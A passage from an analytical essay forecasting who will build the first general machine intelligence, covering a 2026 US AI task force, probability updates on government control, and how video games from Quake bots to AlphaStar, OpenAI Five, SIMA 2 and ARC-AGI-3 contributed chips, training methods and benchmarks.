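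The Force's members include the vice-president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. That period began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so it ends in mid-February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, including "model control and accountability".

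Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is building a system for laboratories to warn the government about hacks, security breaches and other incidents. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to take responsibility. But, according to Stan, nobody discussed new laws or rules at the first meeting. The Force doesn't decide when anyone trains a model, and it doesn't acquire the finished model.

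| Initiative | Officials decide when training starts and stops | Government acquires the model | Government-led AGI project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2024 | Possibly, if enacted | Yes, if enacted | No, only a recommendation |
| Pentagon contracts, 2025 | No | No, it buys access | No |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Yes, for its own models | Yes, for its own models | No, it has a different aim |
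| Dispute with Anthropic, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | No | No | No |

For now, this looks much more like Bostrom's model than Aschenbrenner's, because the regular contact between companies and a government task force is almost exactly what Bostrom suggested. But Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, and he expected a slow and clumsy start. After Einstein's letter in 1939, Roosevelt's administration formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which did very little at first. The Super Intelligence Force could be a similar beginning. The director of national intelligence leads it and a Pentagon official is one of its vice-chairs, which gives some support to the idea that the military and intelligence agencies would run any government project.

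### Updating the 34%

The lack of a government-led project by the end of 2026 should lower the workshop's forecast less than one might think, because private companies would probably be leading at this stage even if the government were going to take over later. A takeover might still follow a disaster, a Chinese breakthrough or an alarming demonstration.

Suppose that private companies would still be leading now with probability 0.7 if the government were eventually going to lead, and 0.95 if it weren't. These numbers are only for illustration. The updated probability of a government-led project is

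(0.34 × 0.7) ÷ (0.34 × 0.7 + 0.66 × 0.95) ≈ 28%.

If the figure for military or intelligence control stays at 46%, the chance that the Pentagon or a spy agency runs the project falls from 16% to about 13%.

The participants already knew in 2025 that companies were ahead, so counting that again would be a mistake. The update should reflect only that another year or more has since passed without a government project.

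The result depends heavily on how much time is left. If AIR-10 is five years away, the government has plenty of time to start a project, and 0.7 may be too low. If it is less than a year away, a government that was going to lead would probably have begun by now. Replacing 0.7 with 0.3 gives 14%, which is close to the Metaculus forecast. So if the first general machine intelligence is very near, a company will probably control it, at least at first.

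All this assumes an American machine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first one is Chinese, and a 50% chance that China's government would control it in that case. The overall probability of government control would be

0.9 × 28% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 30%.

A chance of around 20% that a government will control the first general machine intelligence seems more reasonable than 30%, because the leading companies are moving quickly and the US government has so far chosen to be their customer and supervisor. Most of that 20% consists of cases in which a company's researchers build the machine and officials decide what happens to it. China would have to be much closer to building it first to change this estimate much.

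## Why did researchers look to video games?

Most buyers of AI in 2000 did not need a machine with general intelligence, because a specialised program could do the job they wanted for less money. In *Human-level AI's Killer Application*, Laird and van Lent (2000) thought this was a major reason hardly anyone was trying to build human-level AI. They expected video games to be the exception. Players wanted opponents and companions who behaved like people, studios competed fiercely on technology, and the race for better graphics seemed nearly over.

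Researchers argued that the games industry would need human-level AI for its characters, and so might end up building it. They also argued that games were the best place to train and test it. Even if the industry ignored the idea, researchers could still buy a game for $49.95 and use it as an excellent laboratory, which is roughly what happened.

### From fighter pilots to Quake

Laird's group at the University of Michigan had started with military training. Teaching four pilots to fly an attack mission could take more than twenty aircraft as well as air controllers, and putting a person in every simulator would have cost far too much. From 1991 the group and its partners wrote software pilots to fly the other aircraft, using Soar, Laird's model of human thinking. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that the software flew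 all the American fixed-wing aircraft in a 1997 exercise for 48 hours without a break.

But researchers who wanted to do this work had to learn military doctrine and pay for expensive simulators, and much of the funding was for finished systems. Games came with a ready-made world, and many people at universities play them well. Laird also preferred games to robots because, as he explains in *Research in Human-Level AI Using Computer Games*, robotics researchers have to solve many problems of sensing and movement that have little to do with thinking.

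The group's best-known program played Quake II, in which players hunt each other through rooms and corridors. It had more than 800 hand-written rules. It mapped its surroundings as it explored, and it could see and hear only roughly what a human player could. It tried to predict its opponent's actions by working out what it would do in the same position. If it could reach the opponent's predicted destination first, it set an ambush there.

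In *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*, Laird and Duchi tested what made a computer-controlled player seem human. They had different versions of the program each play an expert for three minutes, then showed judges recordings of these games mixed with recordings of real people playing. The judges rated how human each player seemed on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Time the program took per decision | Its kills for each kill by the expert | Humanness |
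|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 seconds | 0 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.23 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 seconds | 0.71 | 5.6 |
| About 0.025 seconds | 0.93 | 5.0 |

The fastest version won most often, but the judges thought the one that took a tenth of a second was more human. They also gave lower marks to versions with superhuman aim. The number of tactics the program knew had no clear effect on how often it won. Only three judges saw each recording, so the details may not mean much, but the general result counts against the idea that games need human-level AI, because a studio could make a character more convincing by slowing it down and making its aim worse.

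### Why the studios didn't build it

Players also tend to see intelligence that isn't there. In the shooting game Half-Life, enemy marines shouted phrases such as "cover me!" at random while each acted on its own, and players often took this for teamwork. In *Efficient, Realistic NPC Control Systems using Behavior-Based Techniques*, Khoo, Dunham and colleagues concluded that studios should use simple programs that avoid obvious stupidity. They gave their own Half-Life characters a short list of behaviours in order of priority, such as fleeing, fighting and picking up ammunition. One version needed 436 bytes of working memory per character, whereas Laird's Quake program needed 3 megabytes. Experienced players mostly found the characters believable, though their feedback was informal, not part of a proper experiment.

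Processor time was scarce. The Quake program used about 10% of it on a 400-megahertz home computer, so ten such characters would have left none for drawing the picture. *Bots Get Smart*, an IEEE Spectrum article by three games researchers at the University of Alberta, explains that some games had to move hundreds or thousands of characters and could often spend only a few milliseconds finding a route for each.

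Game studios had little money for AI research. Laird and van Lent accepted that a studio couldn't spend more than one person-year on the AI for a game. If a studio spent an extra $5 million on cleverer enemies for a $50 game, it would have to sell another 100,000 copies to get the money back, even if shops took none of the price. It might do better to spend the money on more levels, which players can see in the advertisements.

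More intelligence can even make a game worse. Players don't enjoy losing every time, so a studio wants an opponent that puts up a good fight and then usually loses. According to IEEE Spectrum, the soldiers in F.E.A.R., a 2005 game that won an award for its AI, followed two simple instructions: move to cover closer to the player, and go around obstacles. This made them seem to plan attacks from behind. Their planning method dated from 1971.

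Designers also need to know what their characters will do. If a shopkeeper has to give the player a key, a script guarantees that he does. A shopkeeper who made his own decisions might refuse or give the key to someone else, leaving the player stuck. Laird saw the limits of shooting games and described their characters as "essentially computerized punching bags". He moved on to a game about a ghost who has to persuade or frighten people into moving objects for it. This would require much more intelligent characters, but the big studios didn't follow him.

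By the time game characters could hold a conversation, studios could rent the AI from other companies. In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its game Fortnite, with Google's Gemini model supplying his words. Players soon got him to swear, and Epic had to release a fix. This fits the older explanation quite well, since the studio wanted a lifelike character, an internet company had built the general model, and the character's unpredictability was a nuisance. If "came from" means where people build the machine, the case for a games studio is weak.

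### What does a game teach?

The case for games as a training ground is much stronger. Games keep score, and a program can drive a car off a cliff in one without hurting anyone, then restart a second later and try again. A robot learning to carry real glasses would need new ones whenever it broke them. A program can also play thousands of copies of a game at once.

DeepMind's Atari program estimated the value of pressing each button, meaning the reward it could expect from then on if it played well. It learned by comparing each estimate with a better-informed one:

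better estimate = reward + 0.99 × value of the best button on the next screen.

The reward was 1 if the score went up, −1 if it went down and 0 if it didn't change. Multiplying by 0.99 makes a reward worth slightly less the longer it takes to arrive.

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player who misses it gives the other a point. Suppose that the ball is approaching and the program values "up" at 0.70. It presses "up", which moves its bat towards the ball. Nobody has scored yet, so the reward is 0. On the next screen, the program values the best button at 0.90. The better estimate is

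0 + 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891,

which is 0.191 more than the old one. The 0.90 is only an estimate too, so the program doesn't rely on it completely. If it moves a tenth of the way, the new value of "up" is

0.70 + 0.1 × 0.191 ≈ 0.72.

The program is now a little more likely to choose "up" in that position, although it hasn't scored and nobody has told it that a bat should be near the ball. The 0.90 reflects earlier games in which the bat was well placed and the program went on to score. Over many games, the value of scoring spreads backwards to the moves that made it possible. DeepMind used a neural network to make the estimates, so correcting the value for one screen also changed those for similar screens.

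### Forty-nine Atari games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported the results in 2015 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The program received only the picture, the score and a list of the buttons it could press, with no information about what they did. It reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score in 29 of the 49 games. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel around the side so that the ball would bounce along the top and destroy bricks by itself.

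The program played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, roughly 450 times as long as the human tester, who had about two hours of practice. DeepMind's learning method was general enough to work on different Atari games with the same settings, but it trained a new network from scratch for each one, so the network that had mastered Pong could not play Breakout.

It did very badly at Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross a dangerous room and fetch a key before scoring anything. Random button presses almost never get that far, so there is no reward to learn from. Distant rewards also count for very little. The program made 15 decisions a second, or 900 a minute, so a reward one minute away was worth only

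0.99⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

of an immediate one. A game's score is much less useful for training if the player has to do a lot of things right before it changes.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found that programs trained on Atari games did far worse when small changes made the games simpler, whereas people did not.

### StarCraft II

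DeepMind, by then part of Google, went on to StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build an army and attack an opponent whose base they mostly can't see. There are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a player choosing at random would almost never build aircraft and use them well. DeepMind therefore first trained its program, AlphaStar, to imitate people by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). This alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

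AlphaStar then improved by reinforcement learning. A program that only plays against its latest self can keep cycling through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. To prevent this, DeepMind kept old versions as opponents and also trained "exploiters" to find weaknesses in the main programs. After 44 days, the main programs, one for each of the game's three races, were better than 99.8% of ranked players.

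An earlier version needed up to 200 years of play for each program, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). This version could play only one race on one map, and it could see everything visible to its units at once, whereas people have to move the camera. It beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. MaNa then won an exhibition match against a version that did have to move the camera. He repeatedly threatened its base with a few units in a flying transport, and its army kept turning back to defend. That version had trained for only seven days, so its defeat is more evidence of a weakness in one unfinished program than of a limit of the method.

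The final version of AlphaStar faced little that was unfamiliar. Blizzard, the game's maker, changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test, and the team used only the four old maps that remained instead of retraining. AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it and prepare. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar after repeated games.

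### Dota 2

OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. Its program, OpenAI Five, learned from scratch by playing against itself. OpenAI (2019) estimates that it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months. For a person, 10,000 hours of play amounts to just over one year. In April 2019 the program beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil.

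OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some of them perhaps because of a bad connection. Without those, the win rate is

4,075 ÷ 4,117 ≈ 99.0%,

so they hardly matter. Twenty-nine teams did manage to beat it, for a total of 42 defeats.

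But everyone had to play a reduced version of the game, with 17 of its 117 heroes and without some items. OpenAI tried training the program with up to 25 heroes. After several weeks, it played the new ones about as well as a human at the 95th percentile, which wasn't enough to beat professionals. Hand-written scripts decided which items the program bought. When the game's rules or the program's design changed, OpenAI had to adapt the network and keep training it, which it did more than twenty times. Surprisingly, the program could also play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself.

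OpenAI had expected the project to need sophisticated new algorithms, but found that existing ones worked if it used enough compute. After losing to professionals in 2018, the program won the following year, mainly because OpenAI had trained it with eight times as much compute. Adjusting the network took about 7 × 10²² operations in total, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3's training took a year later. Laird and van Lent had liked games partly because they thought progress wouldn't require a "Manhattan Project", but by 2019 OpenAI was using up to 1,536 chips at a time for adjusting the network alone, and the program could play only part of one game.

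None of these programs belonged to the company that made the game. Valve owned Dota 2, but OpenAI built and controlled the program that played it, using computers rented from Google. Blizzard provided a game environment and a large collection of human games for training AlphaStar, but DeepMind built the program. These projects support the view that AGI will come from games, but only if that means games will contribute training tasks, data and experience with reinforcement learning. OpenAI later used proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind its Dota 2 program, to train language models on human feedback.

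### Chips that gamers paid for

Graphics chips are probably the games industry's largest contribution to AI so far. To turn an object on the screen, a computer has to calculate a new position for each of its corners. If it turns the object by an angle θ, then

new x = x cos θ − y sin θ.

A unit in a neural network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Both calculations consist of multiplying numbers and adding the results in a huge number of similar, independent sums. A chip that can do thousands of these sums at once suits either job.

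In 2000, Laird and van Lent expected the new graphics chips to help AI by taking over the drawing and leaving the main processor free. Researchers instead began to run the AI on the graphics chips. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two Nvidia gaming cards to train a network that recognised objects in photographs. It won that year's main competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By June 2018, OpenAI's Dota project was using 256 Nvidia chips, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). These were data-centre models from the same line of development as the gaming cards.

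Gamers gave Nvidia a mass market, which the parallel computers that DARPA supported never had. Nvidia could sell its chips to millions of people who wanted better graphics, and use the income to develop the next generation. As late as the financial year that ended in January 2022, it earned more from gaming ($12.5 billion) than from data centres ($10.6 billion).

AI would probably have got suitable chips eventually without games. Google designed its own chips, which trained AlphaStar and owe much less to graphics. Games most likely made cheap AI computing available some years earlier. This is again a broad contribution to the ingredients of AI. If that contribution were enough to say that an AGI came from video games, GPT-6 Astra would qualify because it trained on Nvidia chips, while an equally capable model trained on Google's chips might not.

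### People who started in games

Demis Hassabis co-designed the hit game Theme Park as a teenager and later worked on Black & White, one of the few commercial games of its time whose characters could learn. In 1998 he founded a game studio, Elixir. After it closed in 2005, he took a doctorate in neuroscience, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind. He co-wrote both the Atari and the StarCraft papers, as did Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became Google's chief AI architect in 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a keen StarCraft player in his youth, led the AlphaStar work and later became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

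Greg Brockman, later OpenAI's president, helped start its Dota team, and Jakub Pachocki, later its chief scientist, helped set the team's research direction. Neither came from the games industry, so their careers are evidence that games were good training for AI researchers as well as for programs.

Hassabis's career is the closest link between the games industry and a leading AI laboratory, but it counts against the idea that a game studio would build AGI. He ran a studio for about seven years, but started a different kind of company when he wanted to build general intelligence.

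## Do abilities learned in games carry over to other tasks?

DeepMind had to train a new network for each Atari game. If everything programs learn in games were that narrow, games would have contributed chips and training methods to general AI but no abilities. The case for games is much stronger if there is what researchers call transfer, where a system that learns to plan in one game can then plan in another, or outside games.

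### How to measure it

Suppose a program trains on Tetris. Researchers could test it on Tetris with a new sequence of blocks, on Snake, or on loading suitcases into a car. Success at Snake would be more impressive than success at the new Tetris sequence, but it wouldn't guarantee success with the suitcases.

A high score isn't enough either, because the program might already have been good at loading cars. The basic measure is

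transfer = score after game training − score before it.

A better experiment also includes a second copy of the program trained on something else, such as mathematics, to check whether any improvement comes from games in particular.

Some studies measure only whether models that do well at games also do well at other tasks, not whether they learned those other abilities from games. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,000 visual game puzzles and 400 questions based on real images and videos. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.935, where 1 is perfect agreement. But people who are good at chess may also be good at physics without having learned any physics from chess.

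Liu and colleagues also showed four models a solved game puzzle before each real question. Several got better at questions with interlocking constraints, but all four got worse at noticing fine visual details, and average accuracy fell slightly. A single worked example teaches a model much less than training does, so this is only mild evidence against transfer.

### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early large attempt at transfer by DeepMind, which trained programs in XLand, a simulated world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. Software generated the landscapes and the goals, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. It also picked training games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the program at that stage. The final program was trained on about 700,000 different games.

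In tests on games it had never played, it scored at least once in 95% of them, and in every one that a person could have completed. It could play simple versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. In one test, it had to reach an upper floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the edge, then used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it.

Scoring at least once is a low bar, since the program needed only one successful step out of 900 in each game. It also failed some tests that the researchers designed by hand. It couldn't build several ramps in a row. In another test, it walked into a chasm and got stuck, because no training world had contained a hole without a way out. But about half an hour of extra training on a new task raised its reward by 340% on average, while programs trained from scratch often learned nothing in that time.

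So the program had learned something that carried over to new games. But every test took place inside XLand, with the same controls, physics and shapes, and the results don't show whether what it had learned would have been useful elsewhere.

### Starting from text instead

Google DeepMind's next project used commercial games. SIMA 1 (2024) learned to follow short instructions, such as "go to the campfire", by copying people. It learned what the instructions meant almost entirely from recordings of play. Its successor, *SIMA 2* (2025), starts from Gemini, a model already trained on an enormous amount of text and images. SIMA 2 takes the screen image as input and controls the keyboard and mouse, as a person would.

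SIMA 2 trained in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another played, so the model could learn which actions followed from which words. After learning to copy people, it improved through reinforcement learning. The team then tested SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, which neither had trained on. Out of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 completed two and SIMA 2 completed 26.

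New human players found these tests hard too. On their first attempts, they succeeded at roughly 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. They learned so quickly that after two or three tasks they were no longer beginners.

SIMA 2 got some of its abilities from Gemini, so its success doesn't show that games are enough to produce general ability. Gemini enabled it to follow instructions in French and Mandarin, although all its game instructions had been in English, and to understand that a house "colored like a ripe tomato" was the red one.

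The language model wasn't enough on its own either. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite, the model that SIMA 2 is built on, completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. SIMA 1, the closest thing to a version with game training but no large language model, did badly in new games. The comparison isn't clean, because SIMA 2 also had more kinds of training and one more game, but game training and the language model each seem to have been much more useful with the other.

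Game training also made Gemini worse at other things, even though the team mixed in ordinary training material to prevent this.

| Test | Change after copying people | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---:|---:|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Advanced science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*Changes are relative to the original model's score.*

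*SIMA 2* describes this as a minor regression, but that seems too mild for a loss of almost a fifth in science. There is little reason to expect game training to improve a model's chemistry, but these abilities can't be combined in one general system if adding one keeps damaging the others.

### Agents trained on many games

Other developers have used far more games. *NitroGen* (2026), from a team led by Nvidia researchers, presents a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The model learned to copy players' actions, which the team extracted from public videos. In games it hadn't seen, it succeeded up to 52% more often than models trained from scratch. This gain is relative, so if a model trained from scratch completed 20% of its tasks, a model that did 52% better would complete about 30%.

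ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that its agent was close to human players, or better, at most of the unfamiliar browser games in its test. But the figures are the best of five attempts. An agent that wins 30% of the time has a

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

chance of winning at least once in five, so this method can make an erratic agent look reliable.

More recent work has also tried to make agents keep going for longer. *ZETA* (2026) describes an agent that plays through the main story of Grand Theft Auto V, using one part for fast control and another for reasoning about what to do next. This tests persistence better than a two-minute game does, but it doesn't test transfer, because the agent also trained on recordings of people playing the game.

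### From games to mathematics

Other experiments train a language model on games and then test it on problems that aren't games. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, ran the most useful comparison. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on either 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. The games appeared as grids of text symbols, and the model chose a named action each turn. All the copies then answered 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of logic, algebra and other puzzles.

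| Extra training | Correct answers | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 56.04% | |
| Programming | 58.98% | 2.94 points |
| Mathematics | 62.29% | 6.25 points |
| Games | 63.48% | 7.44 points |

The game-trained copy leads the mathematics-trained copy by 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of problems but not in training, so a second training run could reverse the order. Some Reasoning Gym problems are also games, which helps the game-trained copy. Results were inconclusive on two tests that are closer to work people need done, MathArena (competition problems) and SWE-bench (real programming tasks).

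Other studies also find gains outside games. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on simple games such as Snake and improved its scores on visual reasoning tests. Training on two games worked better than on either alone. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used only puzzles, with no mathematics, to train another 7-billion-parameter model after pretraining. The model then solved more hard mathematics problems when allowed several attempts at each.

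The same study suggests that the puzzles taught the model habits that carried over, such as planning, checking a result and backtracking when an approach failed. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made it better at long calculations but less likely to abandon a bad idea. A bonus for novelty partly preserved its tendency to change course and improved its mathematics scores. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study used only one base model.

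This would explain why SIMA 2 got worse at mathematics while these models improved. SIMA 2 learned mostly from recorded keystrokes, which show what a player did but not the reasoning behind it. The puzzle-trained model practised reasoning in words, and the habit of checking one's work is useful in both Snake and algebra.

Winning isn't always a sign of good reasoning, though, because a model might beat its opponents with a trick that works only in one game. *Stratagem* (2026) therefore gives extra reward for reasoning that looks abstract enough to use elsewhere, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

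Transfer between games is uneven too. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) found that training on games about exploring a space carried over best. For some games, training on a different game helped more than training on the game itself.

All of these models had learned from text first. The experiments suggest that games are useful training for a model that can already read and reason a little. They don't show that a system could learn algebra from Snake alone.

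### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a test made of small games that should be new to everybody. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, set up its own games studio to make them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

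Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

score for a level = (human actions ÷ the model's actions)².

If the human figure is 10, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure.

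The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. Each level is scored against a player near the middle of those who finished it, so slower players score less and people who never finished it score nothing for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

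When ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In an earlier preview, a simple search program had beaten the language models. The program, described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025), learned nothing and only kept a map of which actions led to which screens. It typically solved 30 of 52 levels. So part of the models' trouble was that they didn't keep track of what they had tried.

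The test's software made this harder. After every move, the standard setup discarded the private reasoning the model had done before acting, and kept only the notes in its reply. According to OpenAI, the setup also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the setup preserved the model's reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off.

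ARC Prize had reason to be wary of special setups. In its own trials, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without help and 97.1% with software that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. Scores with such software mainly reflect how clever its human designers were. But preserving a model's reasoning gives it no hints about the games, and since September ARC Prize has reported results with and without preserved reasoning.

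| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Scores are for games that the foundation keeps private. Blank cells mean no published score.*

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 100% figure is from ARC Prize's *Results*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's 70.3% figure in November.

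OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. This is a fair criticism of comparing 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different setups. But the headline goes too far, because most of the improvement came from the model. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3%, and on easier games.

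The standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapted one, which lets a model keep its thoughts between moves, is probably fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember theirs. Memory made a large difference. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one.

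### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same outcome. A person starting a business, by contrast, has to decide what counts as success, deal with people who change their minds, and wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

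The score also measures efficiency only by the number of actions, not by the cost of computing. Using the adapted setup at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. The price of running Astra will probably fall.

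The games may also not have been entirely unfamiliar. OpenAI doesn't publish its training tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra had practised on similar ones. The foundation thinks something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. In one test, a Gemini model used the puzzles' usual colour numbering without having been told it. ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful, but a developer could still generate millions of imitations.

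ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence for the games route in any case, because it mainly tests whether abilities learned elsewhere carry over to games. It shows that models trained largely on text, code and other work can master new games, sometimes by using programming skills that practice at Pong would not have taught them. Astra kept notes in a shorthand resembling computer code. When given a programming tool, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added a program to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first mid-year prize to a small language model that also treated each game as a programming problem.

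### Worlds made to order

Commercial games are expensive to make and limited in number. A world model could remove that limit. It is trained to predict what an environment will look like after each action, so it can generate a playable world instead of running one that programmers have built. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which turns a written description into a world that a person or program can move around in. The model generates 24 frames a second, each based on the earlier frames and the latest action. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models a key stepping stone to AGI because these models could give agents an unlimited variety of places to practise.

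Robots are the main reason for wanting skills learned in games to carry over. The web contains plenty of text but few records of what a robot's motors did and what happened next. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports Parker-Holder's hope for a "Move 37 moment", named after a move by DeepMind's Go program that no human expert expected. An agent with enough simulated practice might find ways of acting that people haven't thought of.

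DeepMind has tested SIMA 2 in realistic landscapes generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 could find its way to named places there, although it had trained only in games and research environments. The team reported examples but no success rates. In the game ASKA, a second Gemini model scored SIMA 2's attempts out of 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. Its scores on a fixed set of tasks rose until they approached those of human players. In the full system, Gemini also invents the tasks, so people don't have to write them or score the attempts.

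Several companies are pursuing this approach or a similar one. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sells a system that generates 3D worlds. General Intuition grew out of Medal, a service on which players share clips of their games, and raised about $134 million in October 2025 to train agents on them. It is perhaps the closest thing to a games company trying to build general intelligence, though it has players' recordings rather than a game studio. *D2E* (2025) also uses recordings of computer games, with the goal of training robots. Its software predicts which keys a player pressed from the video alone, which would make ordinary clips usable for training. On Battlefield 6, a game it wasn't trained on, it got 63% of the keys right.

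Critics object that simulated worlds leave out what matters most. For example, a full mug and an empty one can look identical from the side, so a model that has learned only from video may have no good basis for predicting their weight. A robot that practises in that model's simulated worlds could learn to snatch every mug off the table, and then spill a full one in a real kitchen. Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse because it rewards any action that works in the simulation, including one that works only because the simulation is wrong.

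Parker-Holder and Fruchter list limitations of Genie 3 that fit this objection. It stays consistent for only a few minutes, allows agents a small range of actions, and has trouble simulating several independent characters in one place. A carer's robot would need to work all day, use its hands and respond to people.

But simulation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube. It varied the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties so widely that the real world was just one more variation. This worked because the engineers knew which properties to vary and could set them directly. They can do the same for the weight of a mug, but it is much harder for the reactions of a confused patient, so a robot will probably still need a lot of practice with real people to learn to handle those.

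## Has it already been built, and where?

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived, citing GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games among other results. If he was right, an independent laboratory built the first general machine intelligence in a rented data centre in Texas.

### Who says so, and what they sell

Brockman told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. He left readers to judge for themselves but added "I think we're there", according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Siegler notes that when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that no contract depended on the term any more. When Microsoft's rights still depended on AGI, declaring it would have had large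 financial consequences. Now a declaration costs OpenAI nothing and may help to sell Astra, so it is weaker evidence that AGI has arrived than it would have been two years earlier.

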